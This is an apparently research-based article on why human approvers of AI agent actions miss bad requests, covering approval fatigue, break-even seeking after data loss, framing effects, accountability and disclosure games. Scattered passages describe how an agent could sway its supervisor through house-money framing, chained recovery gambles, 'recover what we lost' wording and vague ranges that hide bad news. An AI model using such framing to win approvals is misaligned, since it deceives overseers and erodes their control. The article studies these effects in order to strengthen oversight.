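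Two later findings make it harder to say when a warning should appear. Speekenbrink, Harvey and colleagues expected late warnings to have less effect, but found that the amount of earlier experience made no difference and that warnings increased risk-taking. In *Warning*, Erev, Aharonov Majar and colleagues (2026) suggest that a warning might backfire because it draws attention to an act people might not have considered, and if the act usually turns out well, they learn to do it more. Their experiments included warnings about risky clicks.

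This explanation may not fit approvals well, because a request already brings the act to the supervisor's attention. Still, a warning on every script could become less effective as the supervisor approves script after script without trouble. Giving the warning before the first approval is a sensible precaution, but it may not be enough.

### What a 93% acceptance rate means

Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, asks for permission by default before it runs commands or changes files. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users accept 93% of these prompts. Its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

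The 93% figure doesn't show that users approve things they should refuse, because Anthropic doesn't say how many of the requests were bad. If bad requests are rare, catching them barely affects the total:

```
acceptance rate = (1 − b) × share of good requests accepted
                  + b × share of bad requests accepted

With b = 1% of requests bad:
Careful user:   0.99 × 93.9% + 0.01 × 0%    ≈ 93%
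Careless user:  0.99 × 92.9% + 0.01 × 100%  ≈ 93%
```

The careful and careless users have the same acceptance rate, even though the careful user refuses every bad request and the careless user accepts them all. Both refuse some harmless requests, perhaps because they want the agent to try something else.

If users do accept bad requests, there are several possible reasons. Each suggests a different way to get users to refuse more of them:

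| Possible reason | What should help |
|---|---|
| Habituation, meaning that people respond less to a prompt the more often they see it | Fewer or more varied prompts |
| Time pressure or tiredness | More time, or shorter sessions |
| Prompts that don't explain what the action will do | A clear statement of its effects |
| A personal record with no failures | Seeing a failure, or the combined record of many users |

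There is some evidence for most of these. In the interviews and survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners' monitoring of agents varied with how risky the task felt, how much they trusted the agent, and how much time and energy they had. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, users had allowed actions without prompts, and in 31, the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it may authorise any code in the script.

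Those counts don't show how often prompts fail, because people rarely report an approval that went well. The 80 cases involved no prompt, so they aren't examples of people misjudging one. Turning prompts off doesn't always mean paying less attention. *From Delegation to Action Approval* cites usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users approve actions automatically more often, but also interrupt the agent more often.

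### Experiments with planted bad requests

To measure how many bad requests people accept, researchers have to know which requests are bad. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of which broke a restriction that the user had set. Many looked harmless by themselves, such as sending an approved auditor a file that turned out to contain prohibited data. These were the results for three of the four designs they tested:

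| What the prompt showed | Accepted bad requests | Accepted good requests | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The user's restriction and a full log of events | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

People who saw the short description accepted 73% of all requests. If they behaved the same way when only 1% of requests were bad, they would accept about 91% of all requests, close to Anthropic's figure, and more than half of the bad ones. So people with a high acceptance rate may be poor at detecting bad requests, but the high rate isn't evidence that they are.

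Habituation is unlikely to explain these errors, because each person made only 12 decisions. Missing information is a better explanation, since people accepted far fewer bad requests when they could see the restriction and the earlier events. The consequence summary did 7.9 points better than the log, but this advantage is uncertain, with a 95% credible interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse.

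In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people who had to decide on every action approved these seven 40.3% of the time. Not all of these approvals were clear mistakes. For instance, 88% of them let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which some users might welcome. Without that action, the approval rate falls to 32%. Only 21% let the agent post publicly that the user was travelling.

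Another group set rules in advance for actions such as spending money, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind. They accepted 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about, even though they saw about 11 prompts instead of 18 and should have judged them more carefully if fatigue were the only cause. The comparison is an imperfect test of fatigue, because people who chose "never" didn't see prompts for those actions, and Yan recruited some of this group later. But the group also blocked fewer unrequested actions overall. Perhaps people were less careful because they had already set rules.

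Bad requests made up 50% of the total in one experiment and 39% in the other, so neither shows how people respond to a bad request after approving dozens of safe ones. A study of that would need many decisions. If 1% of requests were bad and each person handled 50, 200 people would make 10,000 decisions but see only about 100 bad requests.

An organisation could collect this evidence gradually by mixing harmless test requests with the real ones and recording how many its supervisors approve. The tests would have to be rare, or supervisors might start looking for them. Telling supervisors about each test they missed would also give them some experience of failure, which most people with 50 approvals would otherwise lack.

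## Risky recovery plans after a loss

Suppose an agent's repair script has just destroyed 100 of a company's 1,000 customer records. The agent now proposes a second script, with an even chance of restoring all 100 or destroying another 100. On average, this script restores as many records as it destroys. A supervisor who would have refused such a gamble before the loss may accept it now, because it could restore the lost records. Psychologists use the terms "break-even effect" and "break-even seeking" for this attraction to options that could restore the starting position.

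### House money

In experiments with real money, Thaler and Johnson found that people usually became more cautious after a loss, except when a gamble offered a chance to win back what they had lost. After a gain, people took more risk. Thaler and Johnson named this the house-money effect, because gamblers who are ahead feel that they are betting the casino's money. According to the summary in *Effects of surrounding positive and negative experiences on risk taking*, people treat losses after a gain as reductions in their winnings until the winnings run out.

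Prospect theory explains only part of the house-money effect. With the theory's 1992 parameters, a gamble with an even chance of winning or losing 50 scores 18.8 points below refusing it. If someone has just won 100 and still measures gains and losses from their position before the win, the difference shrinks to 4.8 points, but the theory still predicts that they will refuse.

*How Do Prior Gains and Losses Affect Subsequent Risk Taking?* (Suhonen and Saastamoinen, 2018) found similar behaviour in the records of individual horse-race bettors. The bettors made riskier bets after gains, mostly with money they had won, and played safe after losses. They also liked to break even, though this didn't necessarily lead them to riskier bets.

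An agent could take advantage of the house-money effect by writing that this month's savings will pay for a risky experiment. The savings belong to the company, so losing them costs as much as losing any other money.

### One gamble, two starting points

The supervisor's response to the second script should depend on where she counts from. The loss is still open if she compares every outcome with the original 1,000 records. It is closed if she has accepted 900 as the new starting point. The prospect-theory formulas give these scores:

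```
Loss still open (counting from 1,000 records)
  Stop:    v(−100)                                ≈ −129.5
  Gamble:  w⁻(1/2) · v(−200) = 0.454 × (−238.3)   ≈ −108.2

Loss closed (counting from 900 records)
  Stop:    v(0)                                   =    0
  Gamble:  w⁺(1/2) · v(100) + w⁻(1/2) · v(−100)
           = 0.421 × 57.5 + 0.454 × (−129.5)      ≈  −34.6
```

She accepts the gamble if the loss is open and refuses it if the loss is closed. When the loss is open, loss aversion does not affect her choice. About half of the gamble's advantage comes from diminishing sensitivity and half from underweighting the 50% chance of failure. When the loss is closed, loss aversion accounts for nearly all of the script's negative score.

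Under the same formulas, the starting point could change the odds she accepts. With an open loss, she would run the script if its chance of success were above about 36%, even though at 36% it would destroy 28 more records than it restored, on average. With a closed loss, she would need a chance of about 79%.

### Realised and unrealised losses

Imas (2016) distinguished realised losses from paper losses in *The Realization Effect* to explain why some studies find more risk-taking after a loss and others find less. A loss is realised when money changes hands. Until then it is a paper loss, which a person may still hope to reverse.

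In Imas's first experiment, students made four bets on the roll of a die, with up to $2 to bet each time. They had a 1/6 chance of getting back seven times their stake and otherwise lost it. After the third bet, some of those who were behind had to pay their losses in cash, while others were only told how much they had lost. On the fourth bet, those who had not paid raised their stake by 23 cents on average, while those who had paid cut theirs by 15 cents. This 38-cent difference comes from only 53 people, because he analysed only those who had lost all three bets. Each dollar staked returned about $1.17 on average, so betting more increased a student's expected winnings.

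Merkle, Müller-Dethard and Weber (2020), in *Closing a mental account*, repeated the experiment with 203 people in Germany, then tried two other lotteries with another 304. They also looked at people who were ahead after three bets. The table shows how much more the stake rose (or less it fell) when the earlier result stayed on paper:

| Lottery | After losses | After gains |
|---|---|---|
| 1/6 chance of 7 times the stake | 16 cents (115 people) | 22 cents (71 people) |
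| 1/2 chance of 2.33 times the stake | 8 cents (37 people) | −3 cents (57 people) |
| 5/6 chance of 1.4 times the stake | 5 cents (70 people) | 0 cents (134 people) |

The 16-cent difference after losses was less than half of Imas's and could have been due to chance (p = 0.12). Combining the two samples gave a difference of 24 cents, which is unlikely to be due to chance. The 22-cent difference after gains was statistically significant by itself.

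In the German replication of Imas's experiment, people who had paid their losses bet differently from people with only paper losses, mostly because those who had paid became more careful. Those with paper losses raised their stake by only 4 cents. They may not have needed to bet more, because they were already betting 78 cents and a winning bet of 45 cents would have recovered the roughly €2.67 they had lost.

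The even-chance lottery is closest to the supervisor's second script, and it gives little support to the calculation above. On average, the 22 people with a paper loss staked the same amount as before. The stake rose by 11 cents among those who could still break even and fell by 38 cents among those who could not. Break-even seeking would predict this difference, but the groups were too small to rule out chance. Nielsen (2019), in *Dynamic risk preferences under realized and paper outcomes*, studied gambles with a small chance of a large loss. People took less risk after losing, and whether the loss was realised made little difference.

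On this evidence, an open loss is most likely to matter when the recovery plan is unlikely to work, such as a script with a small chance of restoring all the lost records and a large chance of destroying a few more. An agent could propose several such plans in a row, and the further loss each one risked would look small compared with the loss it might reverse.

People may also take less risk after closing a loss than they did before it. In Merkle and colleagues' study, participants who had paid for their losses staked 22 cents less on the fourth bet than on the first. This fits the earlier finding that most people expect a small loss to hurt more when it follows another loss.

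### Gamblers and traders

Zhang, Imas and Clark (2024), in *A Clean Slate*, tested whether a simulated withdrawal could close a loss. They had 689 online gamblers make nine bets with imaginary money. After six bets, when everyone was behind, some participants cashed out of one gambling website and deposited the remainder in another. The rest saw their balance and carried on. Participants bet a percentage of their balance each time, and the researchers measured how that percentage changed between the sixth and seventh bets.

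Among people without gambling problems, the change was 6.9 percentage points lower after cashing out (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 12.8). The estimated differences were 1.9 points for people at risk of gambling problems and 5.5 points for people who had them, and neither was clearly different from zero. But the three groups did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that the method fails for people with gambling problems.

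It is also unclear whether cashing out worked by closing a mental account. Fewer than half of the people who cashed out thought of their nine bets as two sessions, and those who did changed their betting no more than the rest.

Zhang and colleagues describe similar patterns outside the laboratory. Visitors to a Swiss casino took more risk after losses during a visit, but less on the visit after a losing one. Retail traders were less likely to reinvest after circumstances outside their control had forced them to realise a loss. The casino visitors had time to calm down between visits, which could explain their caution equally well. However, Zhang and colleagues report that participants in *Behavior when the chips are down* (Stivers, Tsang and colleagues, 2020), who bet with tokens instead of cash, chased their losses whether or not these were realised.

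### Planning to stop

People often take more risk after a loss than they had planned. *Dynamic Inconsistency in Risky Choice* (Heimer, Iliewa and colleagues, 2025) compared people's plans with their later decisions, using experiments and brokerage data. People planned to keep taking risks after gains and to stop after losses, but they stopped too early when they were ahead and chased their losses when they were behind. More people accepted a risk when they could commit to their original plan.

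An agent that writes "we can always stop if it goes badly" is therefore relying on a plan the supervisor may abandon. She could set a limit when she approves the first script, such as no further repairs once 20 records have been lost, and have the system enforce it. The limit might still be wrong, but she would have chosen it before there was a loss to recover.

### Taking a risk or refusing to give up

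Break-even seeking resembles two other tendencies that also keep failing projects alive. In sunk-cost reasoning, people continue with something because of the money, time or effort they have already put into it. In escalation of commitment, they put more into a failing course of action, especially one they chose themselves. These examples show how the three can differ:

| Tendency | What the supervisor approves | Her reason | Does it require a gamble? |
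|---|---|---|---|
| Break-even seeking | A new vendor's risky recovery tool | It might restore every lost record | Yes |
| Sunk-cost reasoning | Finishing a half-built tool when a better one costs less | The company has already paid for half of it | No |
| Escalation of commitment | More money for a failing migration | She chose it and wants to have been right | No |

In the first case, the supervisor takes a risk but doesn't persist, since they abandon the old tool. The other two involve persistence but may carry no risk, because someone can knowingly finish a tool that is certain to be worse. Running the same failed script again with more records at stake could involve all three.

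Barry Staw ran the classic experiment on escalation in 1976. Participants imagined they were a company's finance chief and gave $10 million to one of two product lines. After reading how both had performed over the next five years, they divided another $20 million between them. People gave far more to a failing line if they had picked it themselves than if somebody else had.

Later attempts to repeat this have had mixed results. In *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021) gave 365 people a Polish translation of the problem. Participants put more money into lines that were doing well, and it made no difference who had made the first choice. But Staw's participants had also justified that choice in writing, which could have made them more committed to it. Białek and colleagues left out this step. *A Replication and Extension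 of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) reports partial support for Staw's results. FORRT, a project that tracks replications, also lists a 2022 attempt with mixed results.

The evidence on sunk costs is mixed too. Białek and colleagues cite a study in which the same people showed a sunk-cost effect in imaginary scenarios and the opposite effect in a behavioural task. People may persist partly because they dislike waste. *Revisiting the Psychology of Waste* repeated three older studies of this motive and confirmed the findings of two. In one scenario, participants rated avoiding waste as the most important reason for their choice.

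The remedy depends on the cause of the risky choice. Handing the decision to a new supervisor should help if the first one is defending her own earlier choice. It would do less to reduce break-even seeking if the new supervisor also measures losses against the original 1,000 records.

### "Recover what we lost" or "starting from here"

The agent's wording can encourage the supervisor to count from either level:

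| Starting point | Description of the second script |
|---|---|
| 1,000 records | "This gives us an even chance to recover the 100 records we lost. If it fails, we will have lost 200." |
| 900 records | "Starting from today's 900 records, this has an even chance of adding 100 or losing 100." |

If a supervisor knows that the database used to hold 1,000 records, these descriptions give her the same information, so any difference in her answers would be a framing effect.

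None of the experiments above tested this pair of sentences on people approving a plan. The closest evidence comes from online versions of Imas's experiment, in which Merkle and colleagues had participants "realise" a loss by typing "closed". This worked with the original instructions. When they modestly changed the design, the result depended on how the instructions related the last bet to the earlier ones. Wording may therefore affect whether a loss feels final, but a supervisor could easily keep thinking about the lost 100 records after reading "starting from here".

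Closing the loss isn't always the better choice either. If the second script had a 70% chance of success, on average it would restore 40 more records than it destroyed. But the calculation above predicts that a supervisor counting from 900 would refuse it, because she would want a chance of about 79%. The agent could avoid suggesting either starting point by giving the final totals: 900 records if she stops, and an even chance of 1,000 or 800 if she runs the script.

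### When a recovery gamble makes sense

Sometimes getting back to the original level is valuable in itself. Suppose each lost record costs the company $200, and it will also lose a $50,000 contract unless all 1,000 records are back by Friday:

```
Stop:                100 × $200 + $50,000        = $70,000
Script succeeds:                                   $0
Script fails:        200 × $200 + $50,000        = $90,000
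Script on average:   1/2 × $0 + 1/2 × $90,000    = $45,000
```

Here the script is better by $25,000 on average, and it is worth running if its chance of success is above about 22%. Without the contract, that chance would have to be above 50%. The supervisor can check her reasons by imagining that she took over the database this morning, with 900 records and the same Friday deadline. The contract would still justify the gamble, but a wish to undo the earlier mistake wouldn't, because the mistake wouldn't be hers and she would never have had the other 100 records.

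Solvency creates a similar threshold. A company that has $900,000 and owes $1 million tomorrow will fail if it does nothing, so its owners may want to gamble $100,000 even at poor odds. But the creditors bear the loss if the gamble fails. If it has a 30% chance of leaving the company with $1 million and a 70% chance of leaving it with $800,000, the creditors would receive $860,000 on average instead of a certain $900,000.

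A supervisor who expects to be fired over 100 missing records is in much the same position as those owners. Losing 200 may be no worse for her than losing 100, so the second script could be worth the risk for her but not for the customers.

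## Making approvers justify their decisions

An organisation could try to keep an agent's wording from swaying a supervisor by requiring her to explain her decisions. Psychologists call the expectation of having to explain a decision to someone "accountability". Accountability should help if wording sways people because they haven't thought hard enough. But a person who thinks harder about "saves 200 records" may only come up with more reasons to like saving them.

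### What she must explain, and to whom

In 1999, the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock distinguished accountability for the process from accountability for the outcome. A supervisor who is accountable for her process has to show that she checked the figures and compared the alternatives. If she is accountable for the outcome, her manager looks only at whether the records survived.

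The effect of having to justify a decision also depends on whether the approver knows what her audience thinks. If her manager obviously wants a migration finished, the easiest way to avoid criticism is to approve it and repeat the manager's reasons. If she doesn't know the manager's view, she has more reason to look for objections before the manager raises them. Once she has committed to a decision, though, having to explain it may only make her defend it.

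Not every form of accountability helps. Lerner (2003) proposes a framework for predicting when accountability reduces bias, has no effect or makes bias worse.

The audience may respond to the frame too. *(Almost) No Evidence of Self–Other Differences in Risk Preferences and Cognitive Processing* (Mayiwar, 2025) cites research by Dorison and Heller in which people had more trust in decision makers whose choices changed with the framing, and thought them better leaders. If the manager reads the same one-sided summary as the supervisor, the choice that fits it may be the easiest to explain.

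### Asking for reasons

Most experiments on this question show each participant one framing of a problem and ask some participants to explain their choices. Early results suggested that explaining a choice might reduce the effect of the frame. In 1991, Paul Miller and Nancy Fagley used the disease problem and several choices between money gambles, and asked half of their participants to explain their choices. The frame had a significant overall effect only on the participants who weren't asked to explain.

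LeBoeuf and Shafir (2003), in *Deep Thoughts and Shallow Frames*, point out that the results were less consistent for individual problems. Two problems showed a framing effect without a rationale, another showed one with a rationale, and several showed no effect either way.

Takemura's two experiments also had different results. In 1994, people who justified their choices showed no framing effect. In 1993, 54% of the people who gave a justification chose the gamble in the gain frame and 81% did in the loss frame. Takemura didn't count this as a framing effect, because most people preferred the gamble in both frames. LeBoeuf and Shafir do count it. The 27-point gap is about as large as those in most experiments on the disease problem.

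*Debiasing the Framing Effect in Younger and Older Adults' Medical Decision Making* (Woodhead, 2006) describes a 1997 experiment by Winston Sieck and Frank Yates. One group wrote why their choice was the "smart thing to do" before making it. A second group knew they would have to write about their choice afterwards, and a third had no writing to do. In the disease problem, the group that wrote first showed no framing effect, but the other two did. In a second problem, about a scholarship, all three groups showed one.

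Even with the disease problem, the framing effect shrank but did not disappear. According to LeBoeuf and Shafir, the people who wrote first still differed by 18 points between frames. These people had also spent 50 minutes on the problem before choosing, so the delay may have helped as much as the writing.

LeBoeuf and Shafir then ran a larger test with 365 Princeton students and seven problems, including the disease and lung cancer problems. Half of the students had to "briefly tell us the rationale" for their preference. All seven problems showed a framing effect. In the disease problem, 28% chose the gamble in the gain frame and 68% in the loss frame. Asking for a rationale didn't significantly reduce the effect in any problem. In the lung cancer problem, the effect was larger among students asked for a rationale, though one such result among so many tests could easily be due to chance.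 Students who enjoyed effortful thinking were as susceptible to framing as the rest.

Timing might explain why Sieck and Yates got a better result. A short rationale written alongside a choice can just describe a decision the person has already made. But the evidence on timing is unclear, because accounts of Miller and Fagley's experiment differ. Woodhead says their participants gave reasons before choosing, while LeBoeuf and Shafir call the experiment's instruction virtually identical to their own.

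Explaining a choice to other people doesn't reliably help either. Milch (2008) studied existing groups who discussed a risky choice before making it, and found a framing effect similar to the one in individuals. *On undesirable consequences of thinking* (Igou and Bless, 2007) reported that framing effects were largest when people had the time or motivation to think hard. In one of its three studies, the motivation came from accountability. Igou and Bless suggest that people who think hard about an ambiguous problem use the frame to fill in what the description leaves out. When the context left less to fill in, extra thought didn't increase the effect.

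### Reasons that come from the frame

Query theory could explain why giving reasons so often fails. According to the theory, people search their memory for arguments for one option and then for arguments for the other. Retrieving the first set makes the second harder to retrieve, so people tend to choose the option they consider first.

Wall, Crookes and colleagues (2020), in *Risky choice frames shift the structure and emotional valence of internal arguments*, asked 170 people to write down their thoughts before choosing in a version of the disease problem. People in the gain frame listed more arguments for the certain option, and listed them somewhat earlier, than people in the loss frame. Framing still affected choices, with 71% choosing the certain option in the gain frame and 55% in the loss frame. Since everyone wrote down their thoughts, the experiment can't show whether the effect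 would have been larger without writing.

In a second experiment, Wall and colleagues told 534 people which option to argue for first. Everyone had to argue for both. Some began with the option that their frame normally favours, meaning the certain option for gains and the gamble for losses. Others began with the opposite option. The results imply these approximate differences between frames in the share choosing the certain option, along with those from a repeat that described children with Ebola and included photographs:

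| | Frame's favoured option first | Other option first |
|---|---|---|
| Disease problem | 41 points | 17 points |
| Ebola version | 38 points | 15 points |

People in the left-hand column also considered both sides, so the difference came from which side people considered first. A supervisor who reads "saves 200 records" should therefore start with the case for the gamble, and one who reads "loses 400 records" should start with the case for the certain plan.

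Calculation can also move people away from the wording. Thomas and Millar (2011), in *Reducing the framing effect in older and younger adults by encouraging analytic* *processing*, gave people pairs of money problems like this one:

```
                  Gain version              Loss version
Starting award    $150                      $450
Certain option    gain $270                 lose $30
Gamble            90%: gain $300            90%: lose nothing
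                  10%: gain nothing         10%: lose $300

Final totals for both versions
Certain option    $420
Gamble            90%: $450,  10%: $150
```

Between blocks of these decisions, some participants multiplied amounts by percentages and others recalled the starting awards. The framing effect was smaller among those who multiplied, both for students and for people in their seventies. In a second experiment, it was smaller among people told to "think like a scientist" than among those told to follow their gut reactions. No group received a neutral instruction, so some of that difference may have arisen because the gut-reaction instruction increased the framing effect.

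Calculation might work because adding the starting award to each outcome gives the same final totals, and therefore the same problem, in both versions. If someone only explains why gaining $270 is attractive, the two versions still look like different problems.

### Listing advantages and disadvantages

*Framing effect debiasing in medical decision making* (Almashat, Ayotte and colleagues, 2008) tested a more structured way of giving reasons. In the study, 102 students considered three treatment scenarios, and some listed the advantages and disadvantages of each treatment before choosing. The control group showed a framing effect in two of the scenarios, and the group that made lists showed none in either.

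That is encouraging, but a statistically nonsignificant result doesn't prove that the effect is gone. If Almashat and colleagues divided the students evenly, each comparison involved about 25 people per frame. With groups that small, even a gap of 25 points usually wouldn't be significant.

Woodhead's experiment illustrates the problem. She gave lung cancer scenarios to 63 students and 61 older adults, with an average age of 77. Each person saw either survival or mortality figures. Some listed advantages and disadvantages, while the control group answered questions about topics such as dental hygiene, to make the effort comparable. The table gives the percentage choosing surgery in the survival frame minus the percentage choosing it in the mortality frame:

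| Format of the figures | Students, control | Students, lists | Older adults, control | Older adults, lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running totals | 38 | 22 | 0 | 45 |
| Separate intervals | 38 | 17 | 43 | 40 |
| Life expectancy | 6 | 18 | 23 | 17 |

Woodhead concluded that the lists worked for students, because none of the gaps in the second column was significant. But those gaps are still 17 to 22 points, and with about 15 people per frame, the apparent improvement could be due to chance. Among older adults, the lists didn't remove the framing effect where the control group had shown one. With running totals, the control group had shown no effect, but the list group showed a large one. Thomas and Millar cite a 2006 study in which giving a rationale before deciding did reduce the framing effect among older adults.

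### Choosing for other people

A supervisor usually decides on behalf of a company and its customers, which might make her more careful than she would be with her own money. Mayiwar tested this with 1,337 people working in Norway. Some chose between a safe and a risky option for themselves, and others chose for a client or colleague. Everyone answered in both frames, on a scale from 1 (strongly prefer the safe option) to 9 (strongly prefer the risky one):

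| Participants | Decision | Gain frame | Loss frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| 271 financial advisers | Pension investment | 3.16 | 3.48 |
| 237 local government staff, mostly leaders | Layoffs | 4.30 | 4.70 |
| 239 hospital staff, mostly leaders | Layoffs | 4.11 | 4.44 |
| 590 employees and leaders | Salary negotiation | 3.28 | 3.61 |

In all four experiments, the loss frame made people slightly more willing to take a risk. Choosing for someone else didn't reliably change this. The financial advisers said they relied less on intuition when choosing for a client, but the frame influenced them at least as much.

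The differences between frames were statistically significant but small, perhaps because people who see both versions can match their answers. However, Mayiwar's Bayesian analysis slightly favoured no effect in three of the four experiments, and the samples were too small to rule out a modest benefit from choosing for others. Mayiwar varied whom people chose for, not whether they had to explain the choice, so these results provide little evidence about accountability.

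### Which requirement to use

Stating the outcomes in the opposite frame has the best support of any requirement an organisation could impose, provided the supervisor sees both versions before she decides. LeBoeuf and Shafir gave 292 students both frames of the disease problem about 50 minutes apart, and 72% chose the same option twice. Students who enjoyed effortful thinking were more consistent (79% against 65%), but the first frame had influenced them as much as it had the others. They were better at sticking to their first answer, which wouldn't help a supervisor much if she had already approved the plan.

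Showing approvers both versions before they decide works better. Woodhead describes a 1999 experiment by Bernstein, Chapman and Elstein on drugs that lengthen life but can cause other diseases. One version listed the drugs' effects separately, and the other combined them into a total lifespan. The framing effect was smaller for people who saw both versions before choosing. Similarly, in DeKay's experiment, complete descriptions narrowed the gap from about 24 points to 10.

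In these two experiments, the researchers supplied the second description, so any benefit from making a supervisor write it is a guess. Writing it would at least reveal missing information. Suppose the agent writes "Plan A saves 200 records", and the approval form requires the supervisor to complete the sentence "Plan A permanently loses ___ records." If she can't fill in the blank, she knows to ask how many records were damaged. Software could also do the conversion for her.

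Writing reasons before deciding has weaker support, and the form of the instruction seems to matter. A supervisor told to "explain your decision" may just repeat what the agent wrote. There is better evidence for asking her to argue first for the option the summary makes look worse, but this still left a gap of 15 to 17 points. Expecting a review afterwards has the least support. It didn't remove the framing effect in Sieck and Yates's experiment, and accountability increased the effect in Igou and Bless's.

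A review may still be worthwhile for other reasons, such as catching careless approvals. The forecasting study *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* found that people accountable for both process and outcomes predicted more accurately than those accountable for process alone. They also shared knowledge better than those accountable only for outcomes. A forecast can be checked whichever way events turn out, but a supervisor who refuses a plan may never learn what would have happened.

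An approver who must justify her decisions has a reason to refuse defensively. Suppose a plan has a 95% chance of saving $10,000 and a 5% chance of costing $50,000. It is worth $7,000 on average, but if she approves it and it fails, she has to explain a $50,000 loss. If she refuses, nobody notices the savings the company missed, and omission bias makes refusal look even safer.

Writing reasons for 50 requests a day, at two minutes each, would also take a supervisor an hour and 40 minutes, and if she were in a hurry she would probably start pasting in the same sentence. Hall (2015) notes that researchers have linked accountability to tension at work and suggested that too much of it can be as harmful as too little. It would make more sense to require reasons only for plans that are costly or hard to reverse. The form should require them for both approvals and refusals, since otherwise refusing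 would be the quickest way to clear the queue. Reviewers should check a sample of refusals as well as the approvals that went wrong.

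## Whether people discount wording chosen by an interested proposer

An approver who knows that a proposer gains from her approval could discount its wording, since it might have written "saves 200 records" whether the plan was good or bad. Do people do this, and do they discount enough?

A person who fully corrects for a proposer's wording would give the same answer under both frames if the wording only restates facts she already has. If the proposer has blurred or withheld a number, her guesses about that number would be right on average. Most framing experiments can't test for either result, because participants learn little about who wrote the description or why.

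### A guessing game about two cups

Leong and McKenzie, in *Friend or Foe?*, had 73 pairs of students play a game in which the wording was a clue. One student in each pair, the messenger, saw two cups of water and described one by how full or how empty it was. The other student saw only this description and guessed whether that cup was fuller or emptier than the other cup. In the first 16 rounds, both students earned a point when the guess was right. In the next 16, the messenger earned a point only when the guess was wrong.

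Leong (2020), in *The Role of Implicit Information in Choice Architecture*, gives the results in full:

| | Shared interests | Opposed interests |
|---|---|---|
| Messenger wrote "full" when the hidden cup was emptier | 76% | 58% |
| Messenger wrote "full" when the hidden cup was fuller | 27% | 60% |
| Guesser said "fuller" after reading "full" | 76% | 51% |
| Guesser said "fuller" after reading "empty" | 33% | 50% |
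| Guesses that were right | 78% | 54% |

The wording shifted guesses by 43 points when the students had the same interests and by 1 point when they didn't.

The guessers appear to have corrected completely, but they found out after every round whether they had been right, and the messengers really had stopped giving useful clues. A guesser could have stopped relying on the wording because it no longer worked, without thinking about the messenger's motives. The averages may also hide people who corrected too much. If half of the guessers had taken "full" at face value and the other half had assumed it was a trick, the table would look the same as if everyone had ignored the word.

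The wording of the question probably strengthened the clue in the first 16 rounds, since guessers had to answer "fuller" or "emptier". Leong ran another 49 pairs with shared interests and asked how the hidden cup compared with the described one. These pairs used the opposite code ("full" for the emptier cup) as often as the usual one.

Leong also cites a game by Altmann, Falk and Grunewald in which one player chose what would happen if the other did nothing. The second player accepted this default 90% of the time when the players' interests matched and 58% of the time when they conflicted. A supervisor who reads "I will proceed unless you object" is in a similar position, if she realises that the agent's goals may differ from hers.

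### Knowing that the wording means nothing

In the cup game, people had money-like points at stake and could learn from experience. Leong's other experiments only told people how somebody had chosen the wording, and this made no detectable difference.

In one experiment, 439 students rated a basketball player who had either "made 40%" or "missed 60%" of his shots. Some read that a fellow recruiter had chosen the wording, and others that a computer had picked it at random. A random choice carries no information about the player, but the framing effect was about the same in both groups. In another experiment, a friend read out "85% lean" or "15% fat" from a package of beef. The effect was no smaller when a tear in the label had removed the other figure, which left the friend little choice. In a further experiment, the effect was no larger when the friend made a special effort to use the figure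 that was missing.

Leong suspects that people draw inferences from a frame so automatically that explicit knowledge can't stop them. Sher and McKenzie had earlier compared this to reading a facial expression. Bob may still get the impression that Sue is happy even if he knows that a nervous disorder turns up the corners of her mouth.

Ghasemi, Harris and Newell (2025), in *From preference shifts to information leaks*, ran six preregistered experiments with 1,211 people, varying how freely the speaker could choose the frame and whether the speaker and listener were collaborating or competing. Competition consistently reduced the framing effect, including when each person saw only one condition. Limiting the speaker's choice reduced it only sometimes, mostly when each person saw more than one condition and could compare them.

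Ghasemi and colleagues report that framing effects shrink under competition, not that they disappear, so people may still be influenced by wording they have good reason to distrust. Their results also suggest that a notice such as "This agent scores higher when you approve" might help a supervisor, because it discloses a conflict of interest. "This summary was generated automatically" is more like Leong's message about the random computer, which had no effect. However, nobody in these experiments read a notice disclosing such a conflict, and Leong leaves for future research whether people respond differently to frames chosen by marketers or politicians than to frames chosen by friends.

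### Vague ranges and missing numbers

A proposer can also hide bad news without lying. A college ranked tenth can call itself "top 10", and an agent whose plan restores 200 of 600 records can write that it restores "at least 200".

"At least 200" and "exactly 200" are not equivalent frames, because the first would also be true if the plan restored 500. A supervisor who guesses 400 is therefore wrong about a fact the wording left out, and she might have avoided the mistake by asking why the proposer chose those words.

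Economists study this with disclosure games. A sender knows a number and earns more when the receiver guesses higher, while the receiver earns more for being accurate. The sender can stay silent or be vague but can't lie. In theory, suspicious receivers will get the whole truth. Suppose the numbers run from 0 to 5:

1. A sender with a 5 reveals it, because no guess about a silent sender could be higher.
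2. Receivers then know that silence never means 5, so a sender with a 4 gains by revealing it too.
3. The same reasoning applies to 3, 2 and 1, until silence can only mean 0.

Likewise, a suspicious receiver should read "between 2 and 5" as 2, because a sender with anything higher would have said so.

Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann (*Spin Doctors*, 2021) had 158 people in Munich play 15 rounds of this game. Senders usually gave a range from the true number up to 5, as the theory predicts when receivers might be too trusting. Receivers who saw a vague message or none guessed 25% of the way up the range on average, when the true number was only 13% of the way up. A supervisor who made the same error with "between 200 and 600 records" would expect 300 when the average was about 252.

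That average combines guesses from two kinds of people. Most guesses were either at the bottom of the range, which is the suspicious answer, or exactly in the middle, which is what someone would guess without considering the sender's motives. Deversi and colleagues classed 57% of receivers as sophisticated because they rarely guessed the middle.

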